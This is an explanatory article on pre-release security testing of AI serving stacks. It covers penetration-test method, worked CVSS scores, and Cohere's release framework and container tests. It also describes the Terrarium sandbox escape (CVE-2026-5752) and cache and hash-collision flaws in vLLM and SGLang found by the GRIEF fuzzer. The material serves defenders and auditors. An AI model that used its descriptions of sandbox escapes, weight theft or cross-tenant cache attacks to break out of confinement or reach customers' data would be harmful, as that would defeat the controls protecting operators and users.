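# Security testing and patching of frontier AI models before release

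## What is tested before a release, and how a finding can stop it

In security testing before release, testers attack an AI developer's systems, with the developer's permission, to find ways to break into the software that stores, runs and surrounds a new model. Engineers repair what the testers find, and an authorized person then decides whether the release goes ahead. Practitioners call that decision, or any condition attached to it, a release gate.

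Security testers check whether a stranger can read other customers' conversations, take over a server or copy the model itself. Testing how a model behaves is a separate job, which checks whether it will give dangerous advice or deceive its users. A company can't undo the theft of a model the way it can change a stolen password, because a large language model consists of its weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone with a copy of the weights has the model.

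Most of the method for testing the security of frontier models is older than the models. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-115, sets it out for federal agencies with firewalls, web servers and payroll databases. The guide still applies to model developers because the serving stack, the path between a user's question and the model's answer, is nearly all ordinary software.

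### One request through the serving stack

When a customer sends a question to a hosted model, the text first reaches the interface, which is either a web page or an API, an address to which other programs send requests. The interface checks the customer's identity, counts the usage against an account and passes the request on. An attacker at this point tries to impersonate another customer. A stolen key lets the attacker use the model at the key owner's expense and may also expose the owner's stored conversations. A flaw in how the interface separates accounts is more valuable to an attacker because it can expose every customer at once.

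The inference engine, which runs behind the interface, loads the model's weights and computes the answers. To keep expensive hardware busy, it processes many customers' requests together, so it holds different customers' prompts and answers in memory along with the weights. An attacker who can make the engine run their own code (remote code execution) gains access to all of this. Engines accept images, files and long lists of settings as well as plain text, and each format needs its own code to read it. Researchers have found serious flaws in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used engines.

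The engine usually runs in a container, a software package that holds the engine, its libraries and settings, and sometimes the weights. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) summarises NIST's separate guide to containers, SP 800-190. In its terms, an image is the stored package, a container is a running copy of it, and a registry is the shared store from which machines fetch images. Attackers search images for old libraries with published flaws and for passwords that a developer forgot to remove. *Container security threat vectors* (Colman) lists unencrypted secrets, malware and images from untrusted sources among the image risks in SP 800-190. When a developer ships containers to customers, outsiders can study the whole package for as long as they like. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, ships its models this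 way and promises outside penetration tests of the containers before major releases.

Containers run on a host, which is a machine and its operating system. Containers on the same host share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so they are less isolated from each other than separate computers are. An attacker in one container tries to escape to the host and from there reach every other container on it. Chandramouli and colleagues recommend host rules that restrict which requests each container can make to the kernel and stop containers from mounting sensitive system directories. The orchestrator is the software that decides which container runs on which host, so an attacker who controls it doesn't need to escape from a container.

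A model's arithmetic runs on accelerators, mostly graphics processors, which must hold the weights in memory while the model runs. A large model spreads over many accelerators connected by a fast internal network. An attacker could target data left in memory by one customer's job that the next job could read; the accelerator's driver, which runs with high privileges on the host; or the internal network, where software often trusts any machine that can connect. Cohere's framework includes a safeguard against leaks through shared memory and buffers.

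The last layer is storage, where the weights are kept as files until an engine loads them. An attacker with read access can copy the model. One with write access could replace the files with altered ones, which would be harder to notice. Storage also has more legitimate users than any other layer, since researchers, training jobs and serving machines all need to read from it, and an attacker who steals one employee's credentials may never need to use the public interface. Cohere restricts internal access to unreleased weights more tightly than access to its other systems.

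A single test seldom covers all of these layers. A test of a model container, for example, examines the engine, its libraries and their settings. The container can pass even if half the company has access to the storage service beside it.

### What each kind of test can find

Vulnerability scans are the cheapest kind of test. A scanner identifies the software and versions on a machine and checks them against a database of known flaws, most of which have a CVE, a public identifier such as those in NIST's National Vulnerability Database. Scans are quick, so a developer can run one on every new build of a container. They are good at finding outdated libraries, and they also catch missing patches and some wrong settings. A scanner with an administrator's account on the machine gets much more detail than one that probes from the network.

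A scanner that matches against known flaws will miss a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maintainers. It also has little to match against in code that the developer wrote in-house and nobody else has examined. Scarfone and colleagues warn of high rates of both false alarms and misses, and advise having a person with the right expertise interpret the results. They also point out that a scanner rates each weakness in isolation, so it can overlook the danger of several combined. Suppose that an error message reveals the address of an internal machine, that a status page on that machine needs no password, and that the page leaks a token which the engine accepts. A scanner might rate all three as low severity, or not notice them, but together they form an exploit chain, a route that no single flaw would have opened.

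A penetration test is meant to find such routes. It is an authorised attack by people who work within an agreed scope and time. Unlike a scanner, the testers exploit a flaw, see what access it gives them and explore from there. A successful attack also confirms that the flaw is real. But penetration testing is slow and expensive, and it can break systems. Scarfone and colleagues thought one test a year might be enough for an organisation's network, with regular scans in between. That interval suits a government office better than a company that changes its models and engines every few months.

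Red teaming has two meanings. In most writing about AI, it means testing a model's behaviour by trying to draw out forbidden answers. In security, it means an exercise against a whole organisation, including its staff and its ability to notice an intruder. Covert testing, as Scarfone and colleagues use the term, is close to the security sense, since senior management knows of the attack and the technical staff do not. Such an exercise shows how far an intruder could get and whether anyone would react. It is a poor way to compile a list of flaws, because the testers have to move slowly to stay hidden and tend to get in through the most basic weakness without trying the others.

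A bug bounty is a standing offer of money to outsiders who report flaws. It can attract many people with varied skills, and it has no end date. But for a hosted model, outsiders can generally attack only the interface and the product around it, and most start only when the product is public. A bounty therefore provides weak evidence for deciding whether to release a model. It also produces no record of failed attempts. Cohere runs a bounty alongside its container tests.

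Some weaknesses are easier to find by reading documents, rules, settings and logs than by attacking a system. Scarfone and colleagues call this kind of review examination, as distinct from testing, and judge it more likely to reveal weaknesses in policy and configuration. For example, reading the access list for a store of model weights takes an hour and covers every account on it, whereas a penetration tester would learn only about the accounts they managed to steal.

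### A penetration test from scope to retest

Before a penetration test begins, the developer and the testers agree on rules of engagement, a document that lists the systems the testers may and may not attack, the permitted hours and tools, and whom to call if something breaks. It also covers what to do if the testers come across a real intruder. Scarfone and colleagues advise testers to stop work on the affected systems until the organisation has responded. At a minimum, the leader of the test team and the organisation's senior management sign the document. If part of the system runs on someone else's network, the owner of that network usually has to consent in writing too, which affects developers who rent accelerators from a cloud provider.

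The tests depend on how the scope is worded. "The model container" and "the service as customers use it" are both reasonable scopes, but they lead to different tests. A developer may have a good reason to exclude something, such as keeping testers away from the live service so that customers do not lose access, but the exclusion still leaves that part untested.

The developer also decides how much to tell the testers. To imitate an outsider, it gives them little more than a range of network addresses. To imitate an insider, or an intruder who is already past the outer defences, it gives them an ordinary account and the information that would go with it. When the same people do both tests, the outside test goes first so that inside knowledge doesn't influence it. For applications, white-box testers work with the source code, black-box testers work without it, and grey-box testing mixes the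 two. Scarfone and colleagues find white-box testing generally more efficient for custom software, but it misses faults in the interfaces between components and faults that arise in installation. This gap is important for a serving stack because much of it consists of other people's components joined together.

Giving testers more information about the model makes the exercise less like a real attack, but it saves them days of groundwork that a patient attacker would have done anyway. Before a release, when time is short and the aim is to find as many flaws as possible, it is usually better to give testers extensive access.

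The testers then begin reconnaissance, or discovery. They gather names, addresses and version numbers, list the open ports (the numbered channels on which a machine accepts connections), and compare what they find with vulnerability databases and their own experience. In the attack stage, they try to exploit the most likely weaknesses. Most attempts yield only a little more access or a piece of information, and the testers return to discovery from the new position. A tester who gets inside a container will check which other machines are visible from there, what credentials are available, and whether the container can reach the weights. The rules may require testers to stop when the next step would do damage, which is enough to show that the damage was possible.

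Testers should report serious findings before the final report. Scarfone and colleagues want testers who gain administrator rights on a critical system to notify the agreed contact at once. They also suggest daily reports during the active phase of a month-long test, and a weekly meeting. The final report describes each flaw, rates its risk and recommends a remedy. A good report also covers root causes. For example, it is more useful to report that nobody is responsible for updating libraries than that one library is outdated. The report needs careful protection, because an attacker who obtained it would know where the flaws are.

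To fix a flaw, the developer's engineers normally build a new image with the corrected software, test it, send it to the registry and destroy the old containers as new ones replace them, rather than patching a running container. Chandramouli and colleagues see a security benefit in this, because the image that goes into service is exactly the one the security team approved. It also moves responsibility for patches from the people who operate the machines to the developers who build the images. However, an old image can stay in the registry, where a machine might still fetch it.

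A fix can fail or break something else, so Scarfone and colleagues call for testing it on comparable systems first, getting approval from the system's owner, and verifying the repair afterwards. The strongest way to verify it is a retest, which must repeat the original test exactly to confirm the repair. Retests sometimes uncover new flaws as well. Having the responsible staff sign a statement that they have made the changes takes less work. Scarfone and colleagues allow this but warn that a signature shows only that somebody believes the repair worked.

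### Scoring one flaw

A test of a whole serving stack can produce hundreds of findings, most of them from scanners. Triage means deciding which are real, how serious they are in this system, who will fix them and by when. The usual starting point is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports incident response teams, maintains CVSS. The calculation below uses version 3.1.

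An inference engine might have a flaw in a port it opens for messages between machines, so that anyone who can connect to the port can make the engine run their code. The attacker needs no account, and no user has to click on anything. The attacker can read everything the engine can, change it, and shut the engine down, so the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability is total. The harm stays within the component's own security boundary, which CVSS records as "scope unchanged". CVSS gives each of these judgements a fixed number.

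| Metric | Value for this flaw | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction (UI) | None | 0.85 |
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability (C, I, A) | High | 0.56 each |

NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* page publishes the formula, which for unchanged scope is:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

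Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Score = Impact + Exploitability, with a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

The three losses give 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.915, which makes the impact 5.87. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. Impact and exploitability add up to 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. On FIRST's scale, scores from 9.0 are critical and scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high.

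This is the base score, which assumes a reasonable worst case and is the same for everyone who runs the engine. Each organisation can adjust it to its own circumstances. If the developer's network lets only neighbouring machines reach the port, for example, the attack vector changes from "network" (0.85) to "adjacent" (0.62). Exploitability then drops to 2.84, the sum to 8.71 and the score to 8.8.

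"Adjacent" means the same local network segment or a similarly restricted zone. Under FIRST's guidance, a flaw that anyone on the company's internal network can exploit still counts as "network". If a developer closes the port to the internet but leaves it open to every office laptop, the score stays at 9.8.

Even a correct severity score is not enough to decide whether to release. In this example, the adjustment lowers the flaw's rating from critical to high, so a rule of "no critical findings" would now allow the release even though the flaw is still there. An attacker needs only one foothold on the right network segment, and may be able to buy it as a customer if the developer runs customers' code on neighbouring machines.

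The formula also gives equal weight to losses that a model developer would never treat as equal. For example, one flaw as easy to reach as the original might let an outsider read the engine's files, including the weights, but change nothing. Another, equally easy to reach, might only let an outsider crash the engine. Each causes a single high loss, so both have an impact of 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60 and a score of 7.5. A restart fixes the crash, but the developer can't undo the theft of the weights. CVSS partly addresses this by letting an organisation declare that confidentiality matters more than usual on a given system. At its highest, this setting raises the score of the weight-reading flaw to 9.3 and leaves the crash at 7.5. However, scores usually reach the developer without this adjustment, because software makers and vulnerability databases typically publish only the base score.

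| Flaw | Impact | Exploitability | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full control, reachable over the network | 5.87 | 3.89 | 9.8 | Critical |
| Full control, adjacent network only | 5.87 | 2.84 | 8.8 | High |
| Reads the weights, changes nothing | 3.60 | 3.89 | 7.5 | High |
| Crashes the engine, nothing else | 3.60 | 3.89 | 7.5 | High |
| Reads the weights, confidentiality set to high importance | 5.39 | 3.89 | 9.3 | Critical |

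CVSS scores are less precise than their decimal places suggest. FIRST's working group fitted the formula to its members' judgements about real flaws and accepted a deviation of up to half a point from the intended severity band. A combination of metric values that the group regarded as "high" may therefore score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3. FIRST also deliberately leaves out much of what a release decision depends on, including the number of customers exposed and the money or lives at stake. Because CVSS rates one flaw at a time, each flaw in an exploit chain can score below a threshold that the chain as a whole would exceed.

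### Four outcomes at the gate

Once triage is done, the people at the gate have four choices for each finding that matters.

The developer can fix the flaw and retest, which is the cleanest option but often the slowest. For the engine above, that means building a new image with a corrected version. If the flaw is in open-source software and the testers were the first to find it, no corrected version exists yet, and the developer must either wait for the maintainers or write a patch itself. A new engine version can also change the model's speed or its answers, so the model may have to repeat other tests.

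Developers can mitigate a flaw, which means reducing the risk while the flaw remains, for example by closing a network port or switching off the feature that needs it. Mitigations take hours rather than the weeks a fix takes, but they are easy to undo by accident. An engineer who has never heard of the flaw might reopen the port to add more machines. Each mitigation should therefore have its own retest and a deadline for replacing it with a proper fix.

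They can accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after fixes and mitigations. This is normal and often right, since every large system has known minor flaws. It is reasonable to accept the crash flaw for a week on a service that restarts by itself. It would be hard to defend doing the same for the flaw that exposes the weights, whatever its score.

The developer can also delay all or part of the release. It could open the model to a few known customers first, or launch without the feature that contains the flaw. The choice depends heavily on how the model will reach its users. A company that hosts its own model can replace a faulty container after launch, on its own schedule, but one that has shipped containers to customers has to persuade each of them to install the new version. A flaw missed before release may therefore remain on their machines for months.

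The testers report their findings, and someone in the developer's management makes this choice. Scarfone and colleagues require the program manager or system owner to approve repairs, which is a lower-level decision than a launch. Under Cohere's framework, the chief executive delegates to the chief scientist the final authority to determine whether a product is safe, secure and ready for customers. The argument for such an arrangement is that one identifiable person answers for the decision and has the standing to stop a launch. The argument against it is that an executive who leads the work on a model will also want to see it released. Giving the head of security a veto would correct for that, but the head of security bears none of the consequences of delay and may block too many releases.

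Under either arrangement, much of the harm falls on customers if the flaw leads to a breach, though they did not sign off on the risk and usually do not know that the flaw exists. Business customers with their own security staff can protect themselves to some degree, and Cohere offers support to those who want to run further tests before they launch a product on its models. Members of the public with chatbot accounts do not have these options.

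### Why a clean report does not mean a clean system

Sometimes testers find nothing serious, so their report gives no reason to stop the release. The more likely the tests were to find a flaw if one existed, the more reassuring this result is.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new serving stack has a 50% chance of containing a serious flaw, and that a two-week test would find such a flaw 60% of the time. Out of a hundred such stacks, fifty have a flaw, and the test misses twenty of them. The fifty sound stacks also get clean reports, so twenty of the seventy clean reports are wrong. A clean report therefore lowers the chance of a serious flaw from 50% to about 29%. To lower it below 5%, the test would have to catch about 95% of such flaws, which no tester could honestly promise for software of this size.

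Time is the most obvious reason for the gap. Scarfone and colleagues point out that testers work within fixed periods and avoid techniques that might disrupt a system, while attackers take as long as they like and use whatever works. They also complain that organisations tend to add security testing to development at short notice. The weeks before a model launch, when the date is already set, are about the worst case.

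A test result also applies only to the system as it was at the time of the test. Somebody may publish a new flaw in one of the container's libraries the day after the report arrives. The container's image stays the same from test to service, but the host, the driver and the network rules around it do not, so a clean result for the container carries over only as far as those surroundings resemble the ones in the test. Scarfone and colleagues describe administrators who tighten their settings before an expected test and loosen them afterwards, and they suggest occasional unannounced tests as a remedy.

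A developer can estimate how many flaws a test has missed by having two teams test the model separately. If one team finds six flaws and the other finds five, with two in common, a standard estimate puts the total at 6 × 5 ÷ 2 = 15. The teams have found nine between them, so about six remain. The method wrongly assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. Both teams will tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Two clean reports from separate teams are better than one, but the method can't produce an estimate from them.

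When a report lists no serious findings, the useful parts for the person who has to sign off are at the front: which systems were in scope and which were excluded, how many people worked for how many days, and whether they had the source code and an inside account. If testers spend ten days inside the stack with full access and find nothing serious, that is evidence about those systems in that period. Three days outside the firewall, with the live service and the weight storage off limits, would produce much the same conclusion on weaker evidence.

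## Cohere: outside penetration tests of model containers

Cohere tests its containers before a release partly because many will run on machines it can't reach. Its customers include banks, healthcare providers and government bodies, some of which can't send confidential documents to a shared service. Cohere's *Private Deployment Overview* describes two ways customers can run a model themselves. An on-premises customer buys its own graphics processors and servers. A customer with a virtual private cloud rents machines from a provider such as Amazon or Microsoft but controls how those machines store and process its data. The bank RBC worked with Cohere (2025) on a version of North, Cohere's platform for AI agents, that keeps the bank's data on its own premises.

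In both arrangements the customer operates the software. According to Cohere's *Private Deployment*, a new customer receives a licence key and a list of containers to download with it. Cohere's platform container holds much of the serving stack: the addresses that accept requests, the store of models, the software that runs them, and tools for training them further. The customer supplies the host, the drivers and the network. In *Industry-leading AI security and data protection*, Cohere promises that it will have no access to the customer's computers or data.

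A private container usually serves a single organisation, so the likely attacker is one of that organisation's employees or an intruder in its network. The customer also holds a copy of the weights, so a thief who wanted a Cohere model could target the least careful customer instead of Cohere's own systems.

Private deployment also makes patching slower, because each customer must fetch and install the corrected container itself. In the sample configuration in Cohere's *Deploying Models in Private Environments*, the customer enters the name of the container image by hand, so the old image keeps running until somebody changes the entry. Customers with air-gapped networks, which have no internet connection, copy each multi-gigabyte image across and keep it in their own registry, where Cohere can't delete old versions. Cohere may know which images a customer has fetched, but it can't see which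 ones are running.

Releasebot's *Cohere Release Notes* (2026) lists updates to North on six days between 27 October and 17 November 2026. Cohere fixed security problems on five of those days. A customer that updates once a quarter could have spent most of the autumn with flaws that Cohere had already fixed.

### What Cohere promises before a release

Cohere set out its commitments in its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework of February 2025, published partly to meet pledges from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research group METR, includes the framework among twelve such policies. Cohere (2025) called the text a first version and said updates would follow. Cohere still calls it the first published version on its security page and does not appear to have published another.

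Before a significant model release, Cohere has an independent company run a penetration test on the containers and models. Cohere's engineers patch or mitigate flaws so that the model is "secure enough to launch". After the release, Cohere updates the containers with security fixes on its own initiative. If a customer finds a flaw, Cohere works with them to provide a corrected container.

These promises leave Cohere considerable discretion. It doesn't define a significant release, so it could ship a smaller update without an outside test. It doesn't name the testing company or specify how long a test lasts and what access the testers have. It sets no severity score that would block a launch and no deadline for repairs, and it doesn't promise to publish the results. Because Cohere keeps adding security fixes, the container a customer runs six months after launch is not the one the outside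 testers examined.

Cohere is more specific about the systems it runs itself. On its trust centre, a website for customers' security staff, it commits to an outside test of its production network and applications at least once a year, and to tracking critical and high-risk findings until engineers have resolved them. The reports it highlights there cover its API and web application but not model containers. Customers who run a container need a test report more than API customers do, because they have to defend the container without Cohere's monitoring.

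### The release rule and the case for measurable risks

Before a launch, the group at Cohere that builds the models runs a final evaluation of performance and safety. Under what Cohere calls its bright line, a model is acceptable if the tests show "no significant regressions compared to our previously launched model versions". A model that follows safety instructions less reliably than its predecessor, for example, has regressed. Engineers investigate and mitigate any regression before release, and the chief scientist makes the final decision on the chief executive's behalf. Security staff have no formal veto.

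Software engineers use regression testing, rerunning the tests that earlier versions passed, to check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. Cohere does the same with model behaviour. In one red-teaming exercise, it reworded safety instructions to see whether a model would still follow them, then turned the resulting data into a permanent evaluation and ran it on later models. Each weakness Cohere finds this way makes the test harder for every later release, whereas a fixed list of requirements written in 2025 would not become harder.

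The rule fits Cohere's view of which risks a company can judge. Some developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, and treat a model that crosses one as an unacceptable risk. Cohere objects that the research behind these thresholds is immature. It argues that studies of biological risk look at access to information, neglect the other steps needed to cause harm, and don't systematically compare language models with other sources such as the internet. Cohere prefers to judge risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

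Cohere also wants to judge risks in context. It rates the likelihood that someone will use its models to write malware as low, because employers restrict what staff may do with company tools, but rates the likelihood that a model will accidentally put a vulnerability into a customer's code as medium to high. Because Cohere sells software to insurers, it has good reason to spend more time on the second risk.

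This position is reasonable for container security. A penetration test gives Cohere the kind of evidence it wants, since the testers either get into the engine or they don't. But security and capability are harder to separate than Cohere suggests. The harm a thief could do with stolen weights depends on what the model can do, so a company that doesn't measure dangerous capabilities can't know when a new model needs stronger protection than the last one. Known risks also exclude zero-days, the flaws a good penetration tester is most valuable for finding.

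### Regression as a security standard

A comparison with earlier versions can let through a flaw that was there all along. Suppose Cohere uses the same inference engine in two successive releases, and tests of the second reveal a flaw that lets outsiders run their own code. If Cohere compares the new container with the old one's test report, which was clean because nobody had found the flaw yet, the finding counts as a step backwards and should stop the launch. If Cohere compares it with the old container as engineers now understand it, both have the flaw and the launch can go ahead. Cohere doesn't specify which comparison it means.

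Delaying the launch wouldn't protect existing customers, who already run a container with this flaw, and would deprive them of the new model's improvements. That is a serious argument for launching despite the flaw, but a launch would also expose new customers to it. The new model may have access to more of each customer's systems, which would make the flaw more damaging. The risk also grows the longer the flaw stays open, because attackers have more time to find it.

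Penetration tests are also hard to compare, because the number of findings depends on the testers and how long they have. If one team finds two serious flaws in five days, and a better team finds four in the next container in fifteen days, the second container may well be safer. A company that judged safety by the number of findings would have a reason to hire weaker testers. Benchmarks of model behaviour are easier to compare because the questions can stay the same between releases.

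The word "significant" is also a problem because small losses can add up. Suppose Cohere ignored any drop of less than two percentage points in how often a model resists some attack (the figure is invented). If it compared each release only with the one before, five drops of 1.5 points would take the rate from 95% to 87.5% without breaking the rule. Comparing each release with the best earlier one would prevent this. Cohere may intend something like this, since its wording refers to earlier "versions" in the plural.

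Cohere's best defence of the framework would be that the outside testers make up for these weaknesses. They look for any serious flaw, whether or not an earlier version had it, and Cohere has promised to patch or mitigate flaws before launch. If engineers fix everything the testers find, the bright line hardly matters for containers. It matters when they can't, for example if the maintainers of an open-source engine have no fix ready a few days before launch and the only mitigation is to switch off a feature that customers have paid for. The chief scientist would then have only one explicit test to apply, and on one reading it would permit the launch if the previous version had the same flaw.

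Customers also test containers, and a bank's security team can refuse to install one. Some buyers require an external standard. In May 2026, Second Front (2026) announced that Cohere had achieved FedRAMP High authorisation, which US federal agencies require for cloud services that handle their most sensitive unclassified data. Cohere obtained the authorisation through Second Front's own platform, so it is weak evidence about the security of a container in a customer's data centre. Customers' tests also happen after Cohere has released the container. A small firm without security staff benefits only if Cohere passes on what larger customers find, which Cohere does not promise to do in the framework.

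Cohere has a good reason not to publish full test reports, since some customers would still be running the faulty container months later. It could instead publish a summary that gives the testing company's name, the scope and length of the test, and the number of serious findings still unfixed at launch. Attackers would learn little they could use from it.

### The flaw in Terrarium

Cohere's customers also run software outside the model container, such as Terrarium, an open-source sandbox. A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to confine whatever runs inside it. The Hacker News (2026) describes Terrarium as a place to run untrusted Python code that users have written themselves or generated with a language model. If a chatbot writes a short program to analyse a spreadsheet, the sandbox should stop the program from accessing anything else.

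Jeremy Brown, a security researcher, used AI tools to find a way out of the Terrarium sandbox. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which coordinates between people who find software flaws and the software's makers, described the cause in its notice *Terrarium contains a vulnerability that allows arbitrary code execution* (2026). Terrarium gives the confined program a stand-in for an object normally found in a web browser. The developers built the stand-in in the ordinary way, so it kept a link to the built-in objects of the surrounding process, and a hostile program could follow that link out of the sandbox. The program could then run commands with full administrator rights in the container, read secrets stored there, and reach databases and other internal services on the same network. It might also escape from the container.

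Cohere learned of the flaw on 19 February 2026, and CERT/CC published its notice on 21 April. The flaw's identifier is CVE-2026-5752.

Accounts of its severity differ. The official CVE record, which CIRCL's *CVE-2026-5752* (2026) reproduces, has a score of 9.3, or critical. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) supplied that score, and NIST's National Vulnerability Database was still waiting to do its own analysis in July. CISA classed the attack as "local", which means that the attacker needs some access to the system already. It also recorded the scope as "changed", because a program that leaves the sandbox crosses a security boundary. For changed scope, CVSS uses a slightly different impact formula and multiplies the total by 1.08:

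Score = 1.08 × (6.05 + 2.52) = 9.25, which rounds up to 9.3

If CISA had treated the sandbox and its surroundings as one zone, the same judgements would have produced a score of 8.4, which is only "high". Tenable's *CVE-2026-5752* (2026) gives a score of 7.2, but under version 2 of CVSS, which doesn't include scope. An unofficial list, *Cohere — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories*, gives 9.8, the version 3.1 score for a flaw that gives anyone on the network full control but doesn't cross a boundary.

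The attack requires local access, but anyone who can submit a program to Terrarium already has it, because Terrarium is designed to run other people's code. If a company's chatbot uses Terrarium, that could include every employee.

Attackers may still never use this flaw. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw within the next 30 days. Its estimate for this one, listed on the CIRCL page, was 0.22% on 30 September 2026, lower than for almost nine in ten flaws. One likely reason is that few people used Terrarium, which had only 56 forks (separate copies made by other developers) when The Hacker News reported the flaw.

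According to CERT/CC, which revised its notice on 24 April, Cohere has fixed the flaw in version 1.0.1. This is the final version, because Cohere has archived the project and will issue no more patches. In early reports, The Hacker News thought a patch unlikely because Cohere no longer maintained the project, and BeyondMachines' *Critical Unpatched Sandbox Escape in Cohere AI Terrarium Allows Root Code Execution* told readers to assume that all existing installations were permanently vulnerable.

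The CVE record lists 1.0.1 as the affected version, but this is probably a mistake. CERT/CC, which issued both the record and the notice, last updated the record on 23 April, a day before it revised the notice. The notice's data file also links to Cohere's own release of 1.0.1 and its list of changes. OSV's *CVE-2026-5752* (2026), an entry in a public database that scanning tools use, repeats the mistake, listing 1.0.1 as both the first and the last affected version. A scanner that relied on this entry would flag the repaired version and miss the older, vulnerable ones.

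Cohere has archived the public Terrarium project but still uses Terrarium in its own products. On 17 November 2026 it updated the Terrarium image in three version lines of North (2.1, 2.0 and 1.15) "to address penetration test findings", according to Releasebot. This is good evidence that Cohere acts on penetration tests and fixes older versions for customers who haven't upgraded. However, Cohere had released North 2.1.0 only four days earlier, so at least that version shipped with the flaws. Cohere doesn't describe the findings, their severity or the testers, so outsiders can't tell whether it knew of the flaws before releasing 2.1.0 and accepted the risk, or learned of them afterwards. Users of the public Terrarium can't expect a fix if the same flaws affect them.

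### Command A+ and open weights

Customers can run some Cohere models without using its container. In May 2026, Cohere released Command A+ under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone download, change and share the weights. The model has 218 billion parameters (the learned numbers), but only 25 billion are active at a time. It can run on a single Nvidia B200 processor or two of the older H100s, so an organisation with one suitable server can run it without contacting Cohere.

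Cohere also offers Command A+ as a private deployment, and its promise of an outside test applies to that deployment. Someone who downloads the weights doesn't benefit from a test of the container, because they choose their own inference engine, settings and network rules. Cohere can't send them a corrected container if a flaw turns up. The weights are public, so an attacker doesn't need to steal them, but could still read users' conversations or take over the server.

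Open weights also weaken Cohere's case for rating malicious use as unlikely, which was that employers control how their staff use the models. Someone who downloads Command A+ on their own is not under that control. Cohere accepted that the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot.

Cohere presented the release as a secure alternative to open models from China, according to Openflows' *Cohere Releases Powerful Open-Source Model as Secure Alternative*, a summary of a Canadian press report. For anyone who serves the model themselves, protection against break-ins depends mostly on the engine they install, often vLLM or SGLang, though the origin of the weights may well matter to a government buyer.

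## vLLM and SGLang: flaws in the software that runs the model

vLLM and SGLang are both open source, and companies that sell access to models use them as well as organisations that run open weights themselves. According to OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk*, users download vLLM more than three million times a month. Oligo Security, which sells tools for monitoring running software, found xAI, LinkedIn and Oracle Cloud on SGLang's own list of adopters. A flaw in either engine can therefore expose many operators at once. A developer with an in-house engine avoids these particular flaws, but it needs the same methods of saving work, and those methods cause some of the hardest problems to detect.

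### How an engine saves work

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Choosing each token requires intermediate results, called attention states, for every token before it. If the engine recomputed these states for each new token, a 1,000-token prompt with a 500-token answer would require it to process 1,000 tokens, then 1,001, and so on up to 1,499, a total of 624,750. If it stores the states, it processes each token once, a total of 1,499. The store is called the KV cache, after the "keys" and "values" it holds for each token. The engine divides this memory into blocks, which it assigns to requests and takes back when they finish.

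The engine batches requests because a graphics processor can compute the next token for dozens of them in little more time than it needs for one. The engine's scheduler adds new requests to the batch and removes finished ones while the batch is running.

Many requests also begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions to its chatbot. With prefix sharing, the engine keeps the attention states for that opening and reuses them. If the instructions are 2,000 tokens long and a customer's question is 50, the engine processes only the question.

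An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a base model for one customer or task, usually by a method called LoRA. The engine keeps one copy of the base model in memory and applies whichever adapter a request needs, so customers with differently tuned models can share a processor.

One user's answer therefore depends on records that other users' requests keep changing. The engine must never apply the wrong adapter, give a block to the wrong request or mistake one prompt's opening for another's. vLLM recognises an opening by its hash, a short number computed from the text. In February 2025 a vLLM developer, russellb (2025), pointed out in *Improve hash collision avoidance in prefix caching* that a change in Python had made one input to the hash predictable. This made it more feasible for an attacker to search for two texts with the same hash, which would cause the engine to answer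 one prompt from states computed for the other. The maintainers merged a fix.

An operator can switch prefix sharing off. According to a reply in the vLLM forum thread *Kv cache when disable Prefix Caching*, the KV cache is then used only within each request, and the engine doesn't look for matches between requests. This leads to repeated computation, and the requests still share a scheduler, a batch and a pool of memory.

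### GRIEF: testing with many requests at once

*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes GRIEF, a program that looks for failures in this shared machinery. Fuzzing means sending a program many generated inputs and watching for anything that goes wrong. Most fuzzers vary one input at a time, for example by scrambling the bytes of a file, but GRIEF's input is a timed sequence of requests. For example, one customer might send a long prompt, a second might send one with the same opening a few milliseconds later, and the first might then cancel.

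GRIEF changes the timing of events, adds or removes events, and splices together parts of different sequences. It keeps the sequences that put the engine under unusual pressure and builds new ones from them. It also records which requests should contain identical text, which rules out wording as the reason when a prompt gets different answers in two runs. Every request is valid, and the assumed attacker is an ordinary customer who has no special access and can't choose a victim.

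After each run, GRIEF checks for timeouts, stalls, corrupted answers, very slow first tokens and memory that the engine failed to release. Engines are noisy, so an anomaly at this stage is only a suspicion. GRIEF then replays the sequence with random word choice switched off and finds the first position, p, at which the two outputs differ. It compares the log-probabilities, L, that the replay gives to the two tokens there:

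Δ = L(token in the replay) − L(token in the original run)

GRIEF dismisses a case as a near-tie if the original token is among the replay's most likely candidates and Δ is below a small tolerance. For example, if the replay gave one token a 48% chance and the other 47%, Δ would be 0.02, and rounding could change which one is chosen. If the chances were 96% and 0.1%, Δ would be 6.9, and something other than rounding would probably have changed the computation. If the engine reports what happens to its cache blocks, GRIEF also checks those reports, and files a problem found there only if it recurs in at least two thirds of the reruns.

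Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF for eight hours on each engine, using a model with half a billion parameters to keep each run quick. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which developers confirmed 10 and two received CVE identifiers. Their breakdown by type includes all 10 confirmed cases but only 13 of the 15 potential vulnerabilities, and they do not explain the difference.

| Type of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Total | Confirmed |
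|---|---|---|---|---|
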